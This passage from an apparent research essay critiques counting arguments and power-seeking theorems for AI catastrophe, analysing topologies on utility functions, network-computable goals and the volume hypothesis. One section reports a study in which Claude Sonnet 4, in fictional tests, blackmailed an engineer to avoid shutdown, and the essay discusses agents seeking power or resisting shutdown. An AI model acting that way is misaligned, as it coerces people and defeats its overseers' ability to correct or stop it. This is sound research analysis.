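Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that such arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favor one. Their test case is a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign one of the 19,999 possible sums to each of the 100 million pairs. About 10^430,096,561 of these give the right answer on all 992 training problems, and nearly all of those are wrong on almost all other problems. If each were equally likely, we would expect the trained network to fail on new problems, yet such networks generalize. This refutes equal weighting of functions, but it does not rule out an argument that weights goals by how readily training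 produces them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids equal weights. The agent's utility function is drawn at random over a finite set of at least three outcomes. The probability distribution must treat all outcomes alike, give positive probability to every set of utility functions with positive volume (a condition Tarsney calls regularity), and almost never produce complete indifference. In one sense of "power", an option gives an agent more power than another if it makes available every lottery that the other does, and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent facing two such options is strictly more likely to choose the more powerful one.

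The proof makes little use of closeness. Some utility function ranks a new lottery above all the old ones by a margin δ, and every utility function that differs from it by less than δ/2 on each outcome also ranks that lottery above the old ones. These functions fill a region of positive volume, so a random agent has some chance of having one.

However, a random agent is not always more likely to choose an action that leaves more options open. In an example of Tarsney's, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of the lower lotteries is the upper one with the first two outcomes exchanged, and the second is an extra option. But going up is better if the agent prefers the first outcome to the second, and going down is better if it prefers the second, so a random agent is equally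 likely to do either. Tarsney concludes that power cannot rank all of an agent's options without information about its goals, and expects the theory to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

### Extending the theorems to infinitely many outcomes

With finitely many outcomes, all norms give the same open sets, and counting permutations does not involve open sets. The finite theorems therefore hold under any topology. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend beyond finite environments, where the choice of topology can matter.

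Suppose an agent on the ladder must choose between two doors. The left door leads to every rung divisible by ten, and the right door leads to all the others. On a ladder of 1,000 or a million rungs with no two utilities equal, the best rung lies behind the right door in 90% of permutations. But on the infinite ladder, one can pair the rungs behind the two doors one-to-one, and swapping each pair turns any goal that favors the right door into one that favors the left.

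Topology does not give the 90% figure either. In the pointwise topology, a generic goal assigns outcomes behind each door utilities arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to 1, so neither door is better. In the uniform topology, the goals that favor the right door form a non-empty open set, and so do the goals that favor the left, so neither preference is generic. One can still define the share as a limit over longer and longer finite ladders, but that is an additional choice that must be justified separately.

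Tarsney's regularity condition also needs a topology on the infinite ladder, because "volume" no longer has an obvious meaning there. The natural substitute is to require that every non-empty open set have positive probability, but no probability distribution can meet this requirement in the uniform topology. Uncountably many goals give each rung either 0 or 1, and any two of them are at distance 1. The open balls of radius 1/2 around these goals are therefore disjoint, and a probability distribution can give positive probability to only countably many disjoint sets.

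In the pointwise topology, drawing each rung's utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 meets the requirement. Tarsney's result about added lotteries then still holds if each decision involves only finitely many rungs. Under a stronger result in the same paper, a random agent almost surely chooses option A over option B if all of B's lotteries lie in the interior of the set that A offers. This result never applies to decisions with finitely many rungs, because the sets of lotteries they offer have no interior. Moving a tiny probability to a rung not involved in the decision always leads out of the set.

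Even if a theorem still held after the extension, it would support an argument for catastrophe only if it showed that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Showing that they would keep their options open or have an insatiable goal is not enough. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of a person's goals, but that it does not follow that the person would rob a bank.

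### Closeness of origin and closeness of consequences

Two goals are close in their consequences if agents pursuing them bring about similar results. Regret measures this kind of closeness. Two goals are close in origin if the process that produced one could easily have produced the other. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce goals that are close in origin, even if only one of the resulting AIs would resist shutdown.

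The second step of the argument concerns which goals training might produce in place of the intended one. How much harm such an error would do is a separate question, and a topology that suits one question may be useless for the other. Regret bounds, for example, don't show which errors training tends to make.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related complaint about theorems that assume almost nothing about an AI's designers. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and a theorem that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should exercise some judgment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that this is relevant prior information, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking. Thorstad holds that this difficulty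 must be argued for separately. A topology of origin could contribute to that argument, if someone could work out what that topology is. The obvious candidates are topologies based on agreement on the training cases or similarity of network parameters.

### Agreement on the training cases

Training corrects an AI's behavior on finitely many cases. Pointwise closeness seems to describe the result well, since it requires a goal to be nearly right on those cases and leaves it unconstrained on all others. If this description were complete, success on one set of cases would be no evidence about any other.

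In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that gave it a goal and an unethical way to pursue that goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. They then trained copies of the model on different data and measured how often each misbehaved.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior in the test scenarios |
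|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test improved the test results but did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had this kind of training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose safety training drew on the broader methods in the study. So far, these results fit the pointwise picture.

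The advice data does not fit it. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet training on them improved the AI's conduct when it faced dilemmas itself. It also produced the best overall result on an older version of the audit. The pointwise topology cannot represent this difference between advice data and scenarios like the test. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. Two cases that look almost identical to a designer may therefore be further apart for the model. All these figures are rates of behavior on a finite set of tests, so they are only indirect evidence about goals.

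Earlier training can also settle what later training leaves open. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of their intended behavior, and then on examples of good behavior. Two models with identical second-stage training could adopt different values, depending on the specification in the documents. A neighborhood in a topology contains the goals that remain possible, without marking any as more likely than the others. These experiments concern which of those goals training favors, and describing that requires something like a probability.

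### Small changes to a network's parameters

A neural network's weights are a finite list of numbers that determines the function it computes. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so one might call two goals close in origin if networks with nearly equal weights compute them. Because the list is finite, all norms on the weights give the same topology.

Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that a small enough change in a network's weights changes its function only slightly on a bounded region of inputs, measured by the largest difference in output. In a deep network, the weight change may have to be very small. For example, if 100 units in a chain each multiply their input by a weight of 1, an input of 1 produces an output of 1. Raising every weight by 1% raises that output to 1.01^100, or about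 2.7.

The converse is false. Petersen and colleagues show that network functions can converge uniformly to zero even though the weights needed to compute them grow without limit. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, wx + b), and multiply each unit's output by another weight before adding the results. Three such units can form a triangular spike of height 1/n whose sides have slopes n and −n. If no weight exceeds W in size, the slope is at most 3W², so W must be at least √(n/3). When n is one million, the spike differs by at most a millionth from the constant function 0, which a network with all-zero weights computes, but at least one of the spike's weights must differ from zero by at least 577.

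On the infinite ladder, the inputs no longer lie in a bounded region, and a tiny change in one weight can make a large uniform difference. Consider the goal

u(n) = 1/(1 + e^(−wn)).

With w = 0, every rung has utility 1/2. With w equal to one millionth, utility keeps rising toward 1, so the goal is insatiable, and its uniform distance from the w = 0 goal is 1/2. With w equal to minus one millionth, the first rung is best. In either case, the utility of any single rung changes only slightly, so the goals converge pointwise when the weights converge.

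One might then expect insatiability to be generic among network goals, as it is among all goals in the pointwise topology. It isn't. Replace wn in the formula with the output of a layer of ReLUs,

c + Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢn + bᵢ).

On high enough rungs, only the units with positive wᵢ still respond to n, so from one rung to the next this sum changes by

s = Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ).

If s is positive, utility eventually rises toward 1 without reaching it, so the goal is insatiable. If s is negative, utility eventually falls toward 0, and if s is zero, it eventually becomes constant, so either way some rung is best. Since s varies continuously with the weights, both s > 0 and s < 0 hold on non-empty open sets of weights, so neither insatiability nor its absence is generic. If an untrained network has ten of these units, with weights drawn independently from a bell curve centered on zero, its goal is insatiable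 with probability 49.95%.

### Goals that no network can have

Suppose the outcomes form a closed and bounded region, such as an interval or a cube, and an AI's goal is a continuous function on that region that some neural network computes. Under the uniform norm, the functions that finite networks can compute form a meager set, even when networks of all finite sizes are included. The proof requires each unit to apply a continuous activation function, such as max(0, x).

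- Fix the arrangement of layers and units, and allow only weights between −m and m for some whole number m. These lists of weights form a compact set. The function varies continuously with the weights, so the resulting functions form a compact set too, as Petersen and colleagues note.
- A compact set of functions on this region cannot contain a ball. A ball of radius r around a function f contains infinitely many functions that consist of f plus a single spike of height r/2, with all the spikes in separate places. Any two of these functions are r/2 apart, so no sequence of different ones converges, whereas every sequence in a compact set has a convergent subsequence.
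- A compact set is closed, and a closed set that contains no ball is nowhere dense.
- There are countably many arrangements and countably many choices of m. The network functions are therefore a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

If the activation function is not a polynomial, the network functions are also dense, by the universal approximation theorem. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) gives a proof that uses the Baire category theorem. The proof smooths the activation function by averaging it with a smooth bump. If every bump supported on some interval produced a polynomial, Baire's theorem would give a common bound on the degrees of these polynomials, and the activation function would itself have to be a polynomial. So some bump produces a function that is not a polynomial, and sums of shifted and rescaled copies of that function can approximate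 any continuous function.

Network functions are thus to continuous functions roughly what rational numbers are to real numbers. The continuous functions that no network computes form a residual set, so a property can be generic without any network having it. Morris's theorem about the best long-run behavior for a generic continuous reward gives an example of such a property. No Lipschitz reward has it, and standard networks compute only Lipschitz rewards because their activation functions are Lipschitz.

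Strengthening "residual" to "open and dense" helps only a little. Network functions are dense, so every non-empty open set contains some of them, but the networks that compute them may be enormous. For any fixed limit on the size of a network and its weights, the functions that no network within the limit can compute form an open dense set.

For the usual activation functions, the functions that a real language model can compute as its weights vary still form a meager set, even though its inputs do not form a continuous region. A finite vocabulary and a limited text length allow only finitely many inputs, so the space of functions has finitely many dimensions, and a large enough network might compute all of them. Real networks are far too small for that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ different three-token inputs, over a hundred times the number of weights in a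 trillion-weight network. The map from weights to functions has bounded steepness on every bounded region, so it cannot fill a space with more dimensions than there are weights.

Belrose and Pope would raise a different objection. They regard goals as descriptions of behavior and doubt that an AI contains a separate function representing its goal. But the proof also applies to behavior, as long as a network computes it.

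None of this makes dangerous goals unlikely. If a network computes an AI's goal, that goal is certain to belong to a meager set, so we can't infer from membership in a meager set that a goal is improbable. Similarly, Wilson's residual set has length zero, so a number drawn at random falls in its meager complement with probability one.

### What a defender could still claim

A defender of the argument might rely only on properties that are generic under every plausible topology. A convenient test is whether the set of utility functions with the property is open in the topology with the fewest open sets and dense in the one with the most. If so, the set is open and dense in every topology in between.

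For any two rungs of the ladder, the set of goals that give them different utilities passes this test for the pointwise and box topologies. There are countably many pairs of rungs, so a generic goal in the pointwise, uniform or box topology gives no two rungs the same utility. If shutdown leads to one rung and continued operation to another, an agent with such a goal is not indifferent between them. This result is robust, but the agent could prefer either one, and its preference could be arbitrarily weak.

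Even this result fails for networks. If every ReLU in a single-layer network has a negative weight on n, they all output zero once n is large enough, so all sufficiently high rungs have the same utility. This remains true if the weights change slightly, so ties occur on an open set of weights. Requiring a property to be generic in every plausible topology is logically sound, but few properties are likely to meet this requirement, and those that do may have little to do with whether an AI is dangerous.

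A defender could instead name one topology and justify it, as researchers in general relativity and game theory have done for their own questions. This would at least make the claim open to criticism. But the justification would have to come from evidence about training, and even a well-chosen topology would not support the word "probably" in the conclusion.

Research that uses probability to measure the size of regions in weight space comes closer to what is needed. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely randomly initialized weights are to land in a region around the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model, where the outputs stay nearly the same. The estimate is 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). The method tends to underestimate such probabilities, but this one is so small that the behavior of most untrained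 networks is a poor guide to the behavior of a trained one.

Scherlis and Belrose favor a version of the "volume hypothesis", according to which training reaches different regions of well-performing networks roughly in proportion to their probability at initialization. They found that networks that generalize badly occupy smaller regions, as the hypothesis predicts. If it holds, a forecaster would need to estimate what share of the well-performing networks' initial probability belongs to those with dangerous goals. This question is much more specific than whether such goals are generic, and experiments could help answer it.

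The most defensible claim is only that safety is fragile under specified errors, meaning that within a given distance of the intended goal, there is a goal that leads to disaster for an agent with given options. This claim doesn't depend on how common or probable such goals are, so a single example can prove it. For instance, an agent that wants at least ten units and one that insists on a million can have utility functions that differ by at most 0.001 at any rung. A developer who knows this has a reason to check for that error or to limit what the agent can reach.

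But fragility is weak evidence that training will go wrong. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on everything else. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Many of them appeared to lie close to the path of ordinary training in weight space, although the plotting method distorts distances. Ordinary training still produced a network that scored 98.5% on new data.
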